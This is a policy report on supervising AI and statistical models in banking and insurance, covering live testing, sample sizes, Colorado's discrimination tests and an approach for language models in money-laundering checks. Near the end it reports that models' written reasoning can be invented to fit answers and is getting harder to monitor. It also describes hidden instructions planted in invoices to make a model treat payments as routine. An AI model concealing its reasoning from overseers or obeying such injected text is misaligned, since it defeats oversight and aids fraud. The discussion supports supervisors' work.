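Project Noor, which the FCA is developing with the BIS and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, would let supervisors check for themselves how transparent, fair and robust a bank's model is, using explanation techniques they choose.

Applying the same test to different banks' models could fix a weakness in the present arrangements. Two banks with identical models could give a supervisor different charts of what drives their credit scores, because one compares refused applicants with the average applicant and the other compares them with applicants who were narrowly approved. A supervisor who used one technique and one comparison on both models would know that any difference came from the models or the applicants. It could then rule out the applicants as the cause by testing both models on the same invented applicants.

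A common tool would also make it harder for a bank to choose the explanation that suits it, but the explanations could still be wrong. If the chosen technique misrepresents models that combine many inputs, the supervisor will get the same kind of error from every bank, and may trust the results more because they agree. Testing the technique on practice models with planted faults, as a bank seeking a waiver might, would help to reveal such errors.

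The supervisor would need some access to each model too. A bank that bought its model may have no right to grant that access. Respondents to the FCA's proposal said some suppliers were unable or unwilling to give details of their algorithms.

### How many loans a pilot needs

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a new model would raise its default rate from 3% to 4%. It assigns applicants at random to the old model or the new one and waits to see who repays. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. Statisticians call the 80% the trial's power. The number of loans needed in each group is approximately

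$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.03 and $p_2$ is 0.04. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The test needs about 5,300 loans in each group, or 10,600 in total.

With that many loans, the lender expects 159 defaults under the old model and 212 under the new one, a gap of 53. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 37 one time in 20, so the lender treats anything larger as a real difference. If the true gap is 53, the observed gap will still fall below 37 by chance in about a fifth of trials, and the lender will miss the problem.

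Detecting smaller differences takes far more loans. To tell 3% from 3.5%, the lender would need nearly 20,000 loans in each group. To detect the original increase among a minority who make up a tenth of borrowers, it would need 53,000 in each group, unless it included a larger share of that minority in the trial.

The lender would also need more than five months to make enough loans, if it made 1,000 a month under each model. If it then gave the last borrowers a year to repay or default, the trial would last over 17 months, while the FCA's second group has about nine months from start to finish.

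The lender could shorten the trial by measuring early missed payments instead of defaults. Suppose 9% of borrowers normally miss a payment in the first three months, and the new model raises this to 12%, the same proportional increase. The lender then needs only about 1,600 loans in each group. But some people who miss a payment catch up, and some who pay promptly at first default later, so the lender has to assume that early missed payments predict default equally well under both models.

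Testing is much easier when the right answer is available quickly. To distinguish a version of an identity check that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, a firm needs only about 430 cases for each, provided that staff can establish the truth in every case. The firm might finish in a week. This makes identity checks a better subject for a nine-month live test than lending, although a tool that catches current forgeries may miss those made a year later.

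A live test can also miss rare failures. Suppose an AI agent makes 3,000 payments in a test without sending any to the wrong account. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. If it then uses the agent for a million payments a month, up to about 1,000 a month could go to the wrong account. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the firm would need about 30,000 test payments without a failure.

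Neither calculation covers a recession, because all 10,600 borrowers live through the same period in the same economy.

A larger trial also exposes more people to the model. If the new model raises defaults to 4%, the 5,300 loans made with it will include about 53 extra defaults. If each loan is £10,000 and the lender loses half of it in a default, the extra defaults will cost the lender £265,000, and more borrowers will have damaged credit records. That harm may be justified if it stops the lender from using a bad model for 100,000 loans. A trial of 500 loans would do less damage, but it would still put some borrowers at risk and would probably not reveal the problem.

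### What sandboxes have taught regulators

Researchers know more about what sandboxes do for firms than about what regulators learn from them. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examines the FCA's original sandbox, which opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms that did not, and were more likely to survive. Cornelli and colleagues think that the sandbox reduced investors' uncertainty and the firms' regulatory costs. Investors may have been right to take entry as a good sign, but the study does not show whether the sandbox improved the FCA's supervision of these firms or any others.

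The FCA's own 2017 review of that sandbox has a similar limitation. It reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group were continuing towards a wider launch. This could mean that the tests helped good products reach the market, or equally that they rarely stopped bad ones. To find out, the FCA would have to follow the products after launch and compare complaints and losses with those for similar products that never entered the sandbox. The review also found that some small firms had trouble recruiting customers for their tests, which would be a serious problem for a trial that needs thousands.

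When the FCA announced its second live-testing group, it reported that applications to its sandbox and a related advice service had risen by 49% in a year. Such demand is not evidence of learning, since firms may apply because the help is useful or because they hope taking part will impress investors.

The economics consultancy Oxera has pointed out that conditions in a test differ from those in the market. During a test, engineers watch the system closely and the firm can limit who uses it. After launch, the system serves customers the firm did not select, staff stop checking every answer, and criminals start looking for weaknesses. Respondents to the FCA's proposal similarly warned that AI models have hidden fragilities that appear only in use and that attackers may exploit.

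Live testing narrows this gap more than a sandbox with invented customers does, but cannot close it. A firm can partly address the remaining gap by continuing to test after launch while adding customers in stages, as the lender Elevate did. But unless it waits between stages, it will learn about harms that take time to appear, such as defaults, only after it has moved on to the next stage.

The FCA's evaluation in 2027 could provide better evidence about what regulators learn from testing. It would be most useful if it reported how many cases each firm tested, what failed, what the AI was compared with, and whether the results led the FCA to change any guidance or supervisory practice. A list of the firms that later launched their products would be much less useful.

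### Many firms with similar models

The financial system could be fragile even if every firm passed a thorough test, because a test of one firm takes the behaviour of the others as given. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse only about one good applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same vendor's model and so make the same mistakes, all three refuse one in 20. A test at any one lender would show a 5% error rate in both cases.

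Real lenders fall between these extremes, since even different models use much of the same credit history. But a lender that replaces its own score with a popular outside model moves towards the worse extreme. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms' decisions can become worse overall when they share a model, even one more accurate than the methods it replaces. Each firm makes better decisions when considered alone, but the firms no longer correct for one another's mistakes.

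In markets, similar models can also cause the losses they are meant to prevent. Suppose 20 funds each hold £500 million of the same bonds, and each uses an AI model that sells a fifth of them when prices become volatile. Buyers can absorb £300 million of sales a day without a large fall in price. If one fund sells £100 million, it reduces its risk and its test looks like a success. But if all 20 funds sell on the same day, their combined sales of £2 billion cause the price to drop sharply, volatility rises further, and the models may sell again.

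In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI could lead traders to take similar positions. Firms can also make the same mistake without AI. UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch all considered their subprime securities safe and lost heavily on them.

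Firms that share a supplier can also fail together, even if their models don't make the same mistakes. If one company runs the AI systems of 30 banks, a fault in its data centre could stop all of them at once. In March the FCA identified investment firms' reliance on outside suppliers as a concentration risk, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Its October guidance warned firms about relying too heavily on AI providers, according to Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). Software updates add to the problem because a supplier can change a model for all its customers overnight. Some respondents to the FCA's live-testing proposal said that suppliers continuously updated large models in ways users could not see.

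A supervisor could look for shared weaknesses in several lenders' models, without understanding how they work, by running the same 10,000 invented applicants through each and counting how often the models refuse the same people. However, the models might agree because they share a flaw or because they have all correctly identified risky applicants. If explanations of five models showed that all of them depend heavily on recent house prices, the supervisor would have a reason to test what happens when house prices fall. A tool like Noor could make such comparisons easier because it would apply the same technique to every bank.

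### The call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to better prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. It also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

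In an ordinary bank stress test, the Bank of England invents a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose. Such a test would not capture the danger in the bond example, which comes from how firms react to one another. A closer model is an exercise the Bank completed in 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. They reported how they would respond to a ten-day market shock, and the Bank examined the combined effect of their actions. In a second round, the firms could take account of how the others had responded.

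An AI version could begin with a 3% fall in bond prices. Each fund would feed the new prices into its model and report what the model bought or sold. The Bank would add up the orders, estimate their effect on prices and send the funds the new prices for the next round. If the 20 funds' models sold £2 billion in the first round and another £1 billion in the second, the Bank would have found a danger that 20 separate tests had missed. It could then ask whether limits on automatic selling, or a delay for human review, would stop the cycle.

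One advantage of such a test over asking people what they would do is that a firm can run its actual model thousands of times. But the results depend on the Bank's estimate of how far sales move prices, and on somebody thinking of the right shock to test. AI agents that read news and respond to other agents would be harder to test, since the Bank would have to simulate the news and the other agents too. Firms might also be using a different version of a model by the time a real shock happened.

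The authorities have since taken several steps, but mostly on other risks. On 15 May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on the cyber threat from the most advanced AI models. The statement reminded firms that they need to be able to prevent, detect and contain attacks, but it set no new requirements, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026). In June the FCA repeated that it did not intend to write AI-specific rules. Its October report met the committee's deadline for guidance, though Rundle's criticism suggests that the report did not fully meet the request.

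The FCA also commissioned a review by Sheldon Mills of how advanced AI will affect consumers, retail financial markets and regulators. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the review made seven recommendations, and the FCA will examine within three to six months which activities it should regulate. This could affect AI assistants whose suppliers it does not regulate. The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will not change.

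None of these steps is a stress test, and the Bank and the FCA do not appear to have published results from the kind of stress test the committee wanted. They could start smaller, with the firms already in AI Live Testing. If several of these firms are testing agents that make payments, for example, Advai could give all the agents the same false report of a bank failure and measure how much money they try to move in the first hour.

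## Outcome testing and explanation in insurance supervision

In 2021 Colorado passed a law to have insurers' models tested for discrimination. The state's insurance supervisor, the Colorado Division of Insurance, drafted a detailed test for life insurers in 2023 but had not adopted it by June 2026. Most other insurance supervisors ask for explanations and internal controls instead.

### Colorado's 2021 law

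The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, religion, sex, disability and certain other traits. It applies to marketing, pricing, claims and decisions about whom to insure. It mainly addresses external data, such as credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and court records, and the algorithms that use it.

Using external data counts as unfair discrimination if the data are correlated with a protected trait and their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group concerned. That outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", which includes the insurer's losses and costs.

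Suppose a life insurer charges renters 20% more than homeowners of the same age, and minority applicants are more likely to rent. If renters' death rate is also 20% higher, the extra charge matches the extra risk. If their death rate is only 5% higher, the extra risk doesn't justify most of the extra charge. The legislature did not specify how large a mismatch is acceptable.

The law calls for both testing and explanation. The insurance commissioner must adopt rules that let insurers show they have tested for unfair discrimination, and insurers must explain to the commissioner how they use external data and algorithms. Insurers do not have to ask customers about their race. They also do not have to test traditional information, such as medical history, unless an algorithm combines it with external data. The public may learn little from this because the documents are confidential, and plaintiffs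 cannot use them in private lawsuits.

### The test drafted for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft test in September 2023, in its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023). An insurer would first estimate whether each person who had applied since it began using external data was Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.

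The insurer would then run a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes an applicant's chance of approval. Besides race, the regression could include policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer would have to investigate further only if a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

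A second regression would compare premiums per $1,000 of cover, and the insurer would have to investigate any statistically significant difference of 5% or more.

Suppose an insurer approves 1,800 of 2,000 white applicants (90%) and 332 of 400 Black applicants (83%), and the two groups are alike in age, tobacco use and the other permitted factors. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the insurer has to investigate. A smaller insurer might approve 180 of 200 white applicants (90%) and 33 of 40 Black applicants (82.5%). Its gap is slightly larger, but with so few applicants it could easily be due to chance, so the insurer doesn't have to investigate further.

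The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, warned the Division about this dependence on sample size. The 5-point threshold spares very large insurers from investigating trivial gaps, but the draft does not address small samples. In comments on a later proposal, the Academy (2024) added that life insurance is voluntary, so Colorado insurers may have too few applications to produce statistically significant results.

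### Estimating race from names and addresses

The draft requires a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts for how common the first name and the neighbourhood are in each racial group. If $r$ is a race, $s$ the surname, $f$ the first name and $g$ the neighbourhood, then

$$P(r\mid s,f,g)\propto P(r\mid s)\,P(f\mid r)\,P(g\mid r)$$

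Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people. If the neighbourhood is home to four in every 100,000 of the country's Black people and one in every 100,000 of its white people, the odds that the applicant is Black are eight to one, a probability of 89%. If the neighbourhood figures are swapped, the probability for an applicant with the same name falls to 33%.

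The regressions use yes-or-no variables for race, so the insurer would apparently have to label each applicant instead of using the probabilities, as Upstart's monitor did. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that this choice and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data could change the conclusion about whether an insurer discriminates.

Suppose the method labels 120 of the larger insurer's 400 Black applicants as white and 120 of its 2,000 white applicants as Black. The table shows the gap the insurer would measure under two assumptions about these mistakes.

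| How the insurer identifies race | Approval rate, "Black" | Approval rate, "white" | Measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 83.0% | 90.0% | 7.0 |
| With errors unrelated to approval | 85.1% | 89.6% | 4.5 |
| With errors that follow neighbourhood | 80.0% | 90.6% | 10.6 |

In the second row, mislabelled applicants are approved at the same rate as others of their own race. Each labelled group therefore mixes applicants from both races, which narrows the measured gap. Of those labelled Black, 70% are Black, compared with 6% of those labelled white, so the measured gap is 7 × (0.70 − 0.06), or about 4.5 points, and the insurer would not have to investigate.

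In the third row, the mislabelled Black applicants live in mostly white, richer areas, and the insurer approves 90% of them. The mislabelled white applicants live in mostly Black, poorer areas, and the insurer approves 80% of them. The measured gap is larger than the true one because the labels partly separate rich areas from poor ones. A supervisor could find out which kind of error it faces by asking a sample of applicants their race and comparing the answers with the estimates.

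### Looking for the variable responsible

An insurer with a large enough gap would have to look for the cause by running two more regressions. Both would include all the external data and traditional factors, but only the second would include race. If the weight on any external variable differed between the two, the draft would treat that variable, and any model using it, as unfairly discriminatory. The insurer would have to take reasonable steps to correct the problem immediately.

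The American Academy of Actuaries objected that adding variables to a regression often changes the weights on the others. For the premium regression, with a single variable for race, the relationship is

$$b_{\text{without race}}=b_{\text{with race}}+\gamma\,\delta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difference in premiums between the racial groups after controlling for every other variable, and $\delta$ measures how closely race is associated with the external variable, given the others. The weights are equal only if $\gamma$ or $\delta$ is exactly zero, which almost never happens in real data. The draft sets no minimum change, so a weight that moved from 5.00 to 5.02 cents would count as discrimination.

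The same test could miss a serious problem. Suppose an insurer sets premiums by adding a fixed amount for each variable, and one variable is an almost perfect stand-in for race. The variables explain every premium exactly, which leaves nothing for race to explain, so $\gamma$ is zero. No weight changes, and the insurer passes the test.

This happens because the regression predicts the insurer's own prices. A regression that predicted deaths would be more informative. If a shopping score predicted early death much less strongly once the regression included race, part of the score's apparent predictive power would come from its correlation with race. Data on deaths would also help show whether a price difference exceeds the difference in risk, as the 2021 law requires.

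### Why insurance is harder to test than lending

Deaths take a long time to accumulate. Suppose a life insurer has 10,000 customers in their thirties, and its model predicts that one in 1,000 will die each year. If the true rate is 20% higher, the insurer will see about 12 deaths a year instead of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error, it needs enough data for the model to predict about 200 deaths in total, which would take 20 years at 10 a year, or somewhat less as the customers age. By then it may have sold many policies at fixed premiums that are too low.

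A motor insurer that expects 500 claims a year from 10,000 customers could detect the same percentage error in that forecast after about five months. But the cost of a serious injury may remain uncertain for years. Lenders often learn about a bad loan sooner than that.

Another difference is that charging more for higher risk is the normal and lawful basis of insurance. Suppose non-smokers pay $300 a year and smokers $900. If 10% of one group smokes and 20% of another, the groups' average premiums are $360 and $420. To make the averages equal, the insurer would have to charge people with the same risk different prices.

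EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the European Union's insurance authority, warns that measures of equality between groups can conflict with this principle. It also cites European guidelines on variables that act as proxies for sex, under which motor insurers may charge more for a powerful engine even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not charge by the driver's height or weight. Comparing men's and women's average premiums would not distinguish the two practices, so someone has to judge whether there is a good reason for the variable to affect the price.

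American supervisors often make that judgement when they review rates. Motor and home insurers generally have to file their rates with the state, along with evidence that the rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In some states, insurers must wait for approval before using the rates. Lenders do not file their interest rates this way.

A traditional filing contains tables that an actuary can read, with entries such as 15% extra for one kind of car and 10% off for a clean driving record. An opaque model with 300 interacting inputs does not produce such a table. The insurer can still use the model to discover, for example, that young drivers with powerful cars have more accidents than the existing table predicts, and then add a surcharge for that combination. The supervisor can check the surcharge against claims without understanding the model.

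Rate filing lets supervisors test prices before customers pay them, but it covers only prices and the rules behind them. A model that flags claims as suspicious may never appear in a rate filing, though it can delay or prevent a payout.

### Insurers' objections and consumer groups' replies

The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, had objected to Colorado's approach before the Division drafted the test. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* reports that the council's senior actuary called an earlier draft on insurers' internal controls "extremely prescriptive" and apparently unworkable. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the council presented its own version of the test in June 2024.

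The American Academy of Actuaries welcomed the flexibility of the council's version, particularly the choice of methods for estimating race. It suggested that insurers might use several methods and consider the range of results. This would be better than relying on one set of uncertain labels, provided insurers had to report every result. Otherwise an insurer could try five methods and report only the smallest gap.

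In September 2024 the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) also agreed with participants at a public meeting that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because they depend on many factors outside the models. In its first letter, the Academy had noted that the Division's draft would combine different products, such as fully underwritten policies and simpler policies that cover funeral costs. If one group buys more of the simpler policies, it may pay more per $1,000 of cover even if the insurer's model treats everyone alike.

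The actuaries also asked why the regressions could not account for health history. If Black applicants in the earlier example had more untreated high blood pressure, some of the 7-point gap might reflect a real difference in the risk of death. This is a strong objection, but insurers should not be free to choose the factors. If an insurer accounted for credit scores, for example, the regression would hide any gap those scores had caused, which is the kind of gap the test is supposed to find.

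Consumer groups had supported the law because insurers can discriminate without meaning to. In the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Support for SB21-169* (2021), a coalition wrote that some practices may "inadvertently" perpetuate systemic racism. An insurer that is unaware of such an effect cannot disclose it when explaining its model, but comparing outcomes might reveal it.

Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, disputes the argument that outcome tests undermine risk-based pricing. Birnbaum argues that including race when an insurer analyses its losses can improve pricing, because doing so removes the part of a variable's effect that only reflects race. This answers the general objection well, but it does not justify Colorado's draft, which analysed approvals and premiums instead of losses. The Division could correct most of the faults the actuaries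 identified without abandoning testing, though it cannot shorten the wait for life insurance claims.

### The rules Colorado adopted

The Colorado Division of Insurance did adopt rules on governance, meaning how an insurer manages and oversees its models. They took effect for life insurers in November 2023. Its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to private motor insurers and health plans from 15 October 2025. The rules cover discrimination by race only, although the law lists several other traits.

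Insurers must keep an inventory of their models, monitor performance and make the board or one of its committees responsible for oversight. A customer who complains about an adverse decision must receive the information needed "to take meaningful action". At a health plan, a doctor or other care provider must take final responsibility when a model informs a decision to refuse or change treatment. An insurer remains responsible for a vendor's model, but the vendor may send the documents directly to the Division.

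An insurer can still use a model whose inner workings it cannot explain. It must describe the model, its purpose and its outputs, which is much easier than explaining how the model combines its inputs.

The rules also require insurers to correct unfair discrimination found through the Colorado Division of Insurance's tests, but those tests do not exist yet. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* responded to life insurers who had asked how to report on the tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* says that the 10 June 2026 version of the bulletin excuses all three types of insurer from describing such tests in their annual reports until the Division adopts testing rules. Five years after the law passed, its ban on unfair discrimination was in force, but the Division had no standard way to measure whether a model complied.

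### New York's combination of testing and explanation

The New York State Department of Financial Services asked for more in its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers underwriting and pricing. Insurers should first check whether their external data or AI systems have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, they need a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. They should then search for a less discriminatory alternative, as Upstart's monitor did.

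In the earlier example, the insurer might explain the 7-point gap by showing that its model relies on prescription records, which predict early death. It would still have to check whether a model using fewer of these records could predict deaths about as well with a smaller gap, say 3 points. The Department suggests several statistical measures but does not set a threshold like Colorado's 5 points, so two insurers with the same gap could reach different conclusions.

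The Department also expects insurers to be able to explain how their AI systems operate and why each variable is logically connected to the customer's risk. When an insurer refuses to insure someone, it must give specific reasons, and it cannot withhold them because a vendor's algorithm is secret. Good test results for an opaque model would not be enough on their own. A post hoc explanation might help, but the insurer would have to defend its accuracy.

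### What insurers may do when explanation fails

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets international standards for insurance supervision. In a July 2025 paper on AI, it advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI systems' results, especially results that affect customers or an insurer's solvency (IAIS, 2025). To meet this requirement, an insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones just to challenge and adjust traditional models. It could also use a complex model directly with explanation tools such as SHAP, if it documents the tools' limits.

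For some systems that process images, audio or text, even these tools may not provide enough explanation. The IAIS would then let insurers compensate with human oversight or guardrails, which are limits on what a system can do. For example, an AI system that estimates repair costs from photographs might approve claims up to $2,000 and send the rest to a human assessor. The cap would limit the loss on each claim, but it would not stop the system from underpaying thousands of small ones. If the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited, the IAIS suggests that the insurer consider a simpler model.

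The IAIS thinks insurers that use AI may also need to monitor results more than they traditionally have, because a neural network can form a stand-in for ethnicity without its developers noticing. Where the law allows, insurers could collect data on protected traits or use census averages for each postcode. Postcode averages are easier to obtain, but they cannot show whether an insurer treats two ethnic groups in the same postcode differently.

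EIOPA takes a similar position but states more clearly when an insurer may do without a full explanation. The insurer should have no suitable alternative to the opaque system and should add safeguards, such as stronger guardrails and more human oversight, where necessary. Systems that could seriously affect customers or solvency need testing before release and regularly afterwards. Unlike the proposed explainability waiver, EIOPA's opinion does not explicitly require the opaque model to outperform simpler ones.

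EIOPA's opinion does not cover the pricing of individual life and health insurance, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, but it applies to many other uses, such as motor pricing and claims handling. A motor insurer in the EU would have difficulty justifying an opaque pricing model under the exception, because traditional pricing models already exist. An insurer that uses AI to read accident photographs has a better case.

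EIOPA says its opinion interprets existing law and adds no new requirements. The trade body Insurance Europe (2025) argued that the draft's wording could still lead supervisors to treat its expectations as binding. BETTER FINANCE, which represents life insurance policyholders, supported the draft and wanted every AI system in insurance to undergo a risk assessment. In August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors apply it.

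### The state commissioners' bulletin and evaluation tool

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the American state supervisors, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. States can issue it as their own guidance. Under the bulletin, insurers should match their controls to the risk a system poses to consumers. It encourages them to test for errors and bias, but does not prescribe a test like Colorado's or ban models that an insurer cannot explain. An insurer could therefore use an opaque pricing model if it had suitable controls and the prices complied with state law.

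Supervisors need a way to find out whether those controls exist. In March 2026 the NAIC began piloting its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions about how insurers use and govern AI. Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) lists 12 participating states, including Colorado, California and Florida. According to the NAIC (2026), the states are using the tool in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in more general inquiries.

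The pilot looks mainly for potential harm to consumers, including inaccuracy, discrimination and a lack of transparency, as Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* reports. It also covers risks to insurers' finances. An insurer's answers about governance can show an examiner that nobody monitors a model or that the insurer does not know which data a vendor used, but they cannot reveal a racial gap in approvals that the insurer has never measured. To find such a gap, the examiner would have to request the applications and decisions and compare them, which again raises the problem of estimating applicants' race.

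The pilot was due to end in September. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that the NAIC expected to release a revised tool for comment that month. Supervisors do not have to use the tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). Some members have discussed a model law on AI, which states could enact. At an NAIC (2025) meeting, a representative of property and casualty insurers said the industry was united in seeing no need for one and preferred further guidance.

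## Language models and the proposal to rely on repair instead of interpretation

Most models that banking and insurance supervisors examine produce a number, such as a price or a risk of default. A large language model produces text in response to written instructions, called prompts, and a bank can use the same model to summarise contracts and investigate suspicious payments. The American model-risk guidance of April 2026 excludes large language models.

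Seven months earlier, Michael Hsu had argued in *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025) that banks should organise their use of language models so that they can fix problems when they arise, instead of trying to understand how the models work. Hsu was acting head of the OCC from May 2021 to February 2025.

### The case for repair

When a conventional model fails, interpretability lets a bank find what to fix. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* gives the example of a value-at-risk model that fails backtesting. Risk managers trace the failure to one component, such as an outdated market data series, and correct it. Hsu, in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, compares these models to mechanical watches, which a repairer can take apart to find the broken piece.

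A language model has billions of parameters whose interactions are extremely difficult to trace. Banks also combine the model with document searches, filters and other software. Hsu cites a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that a true "MRI for AI" was five years away. Until then, supervisors would ask banks for observability, meaning that staff can see enough of what a system did to diagnose and correct a failure.

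Hsu calls this approach outcomes-based, but it requires more than outcome testing, because reviewers also look at the steps that led to a decision.

Hsu recommends three tools for this. The first is chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering, which a reviewer can search for a faulty step. The second is splitting a task into a fixed series of small prompts, each with an output that somebody can check. The third is for AI agents: the bank would keep a log of their decisions, the tools they used and their exchanges with other agents.

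### A money-laundering investigation in ten prompts

American banks must report activity that they suspect is money laundering. Investigating alerts takes a lot of staff time, and the alerts are often false. Hsu would have a bank's compliance staff write ten prompts in advance, rather than just ask a model whether a transaction is suspicious. In the first prompt, they would tell the model to act as an investigator, follow certain regulations and bank policies, and cite them.

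The table shows the other nine prompts, with invented results for a bakery that deposited $9,500 in cash nine times in two weeks. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and splitting up deposits to avoid this report is a crime called structuring.

| Prompt | What the model has to do | Result for the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarise the transactions | Nine cash deposits of $9,500 in two weeks |
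| 3 | Mark each warning sign true or false; check sanctions lists and news | Structuring: false |
| 4 | Score the risk from 0 to 100 and give the weights of the five main factors | 15 |
| 5 | Look for unusual patterns among linked customers and devices | None |
| 6 | Rank possible explanations, innocent or criminal | Holiday sales ranked first |
| 7 | List missing customer information that matters to the decision | None |
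| 8 | Write an account of the case | Two pages about a busy season |
| 9 | Check the account for required elements | Pass |
| 10 | Recommend filing a report, not filing or escalating | Do not file |

Suppose the police later tell the bank that the bakery was laundering money. Someone with only the final recommendation would know it was wrong, but not why. A reviewer with all the outputs can see that the summary was correct and the mistake came at prompt 3. The bank's list of warning signs defined structuring as several deposits on the same day, so the model marked structuring as false. Prompt 9 didn't catch the mistake because it checks whether the account is complete, not whether its conclusions are right. The compliance staff can extend the definition to deposits within a month and run the case again.

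This repair is easy because the fault was in the bank's document. If the definition had been correct and the model had still marked the sign false, staff could reword the prompt or have an ordinary program count the deposits. But they would not know why the model made the mistake, or whether it would make a similar one when a customer used several branches. They would need to test the repair on other cases, including some the system had previously got right.

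Splitting up a task also creates more steps that can fail. If each of the nine steps is right 98% of the time and mistakes are unrelated, only about 83% of cases will contain no mistake. Some mistakes will be harmless, but to find the others, a bank with 2,000 alerts a month would have to check 18,000 outputs, so it would probably read only a sample.

### Steps that mislead the reviewer

Hsu concedes that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer, and that some research has found models inventing plausible reasoning to fit a predetermined answer. This problem has since become more pressing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder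 to monitor than an earlier model's.

A series of prompts is less vulnerable to this, because a reviewer can compare the summary from prompt 2 with the bank's records. Prompt 4 is more doubtful because it asks the model for the percentage weight of each factor. The model generates these percentages like any other text, so they may not match what raised the score. SHAP's shares may have faults, but they come from running the model on altered inputs.

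The bank can check the weights in a similar way. If the model attributes 40% of a high score to foreign transfers, staff can remove the transfers from the file and see whether the score falls much. They can also change an intermediate answer, such as switching the answer about structuring from false to true. If the model still recommends not filing a report, correcting that answer would not have repaired the decision.

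Criminals may also tamper with the process by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read, such as a line in an invoice telling it to treat the payment as routine. Hsu acknowledges that a series of prompts is vulnerable to these prompt injection attacks and can become brittle when a bank uses it on a large scale.

Logs of agents' actions can be incomplete, as Hsu also accepts. Suppose one agent reads a company's website and tells another that the company sells furniture, and the second agent then approves a payment. If the log contains the message but not the web page, and the company later changes its site, an investigator cannot tell whether the first agent misread the original page.

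Even a complete log does not prevent the first failure. One failure may be acceptable for an AI system that drafts internal summaries. But an agent that makes payments, like some in the FCA's live tests, could send $5 million to a fraudster before anyone reads the log, so the bank also needs limits on what the agent can do.

### Testing without agreed answers

A bank cannot repair a failure it does not know about. If the police never ask about the bakery, the bank may never learn that it made the wrong decision.

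In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu writes that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to generative AI, and that banks should instead use evaluations, or "evals", which are sets of specialised measures of, for example, error rates and invented facts. Hsu compares the two to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but require different skills. The distinction seems too sharp for tasks with clear answers. If a model copies incomes from payslips into loan applications, a bank can count its mistakes on 1,000 payslips, just as it would for any other software.

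Money-laundering investigations are harder to test because experts may disagree. Suppose two experienced investigators independently review 500 old cases and agree on 425 of them. The model matches their answer in 408 of those 425, or 96%. The other 75 cases have no agreed answer to compare the model's with, and they are probably the ones where the bank most needs help.

When investigators disagree, the bank can still look for answers that would be wrong no matter who is right. Rewording the file should not change the model's recommendation, and a tenth suspicious deposit should not lower the risk score. Every fact in the model's account should appear in the records. Staff can also invent a laundering scheme, plant it among real cases and see whether the model finds it, but this only tests for schemes they can think of.

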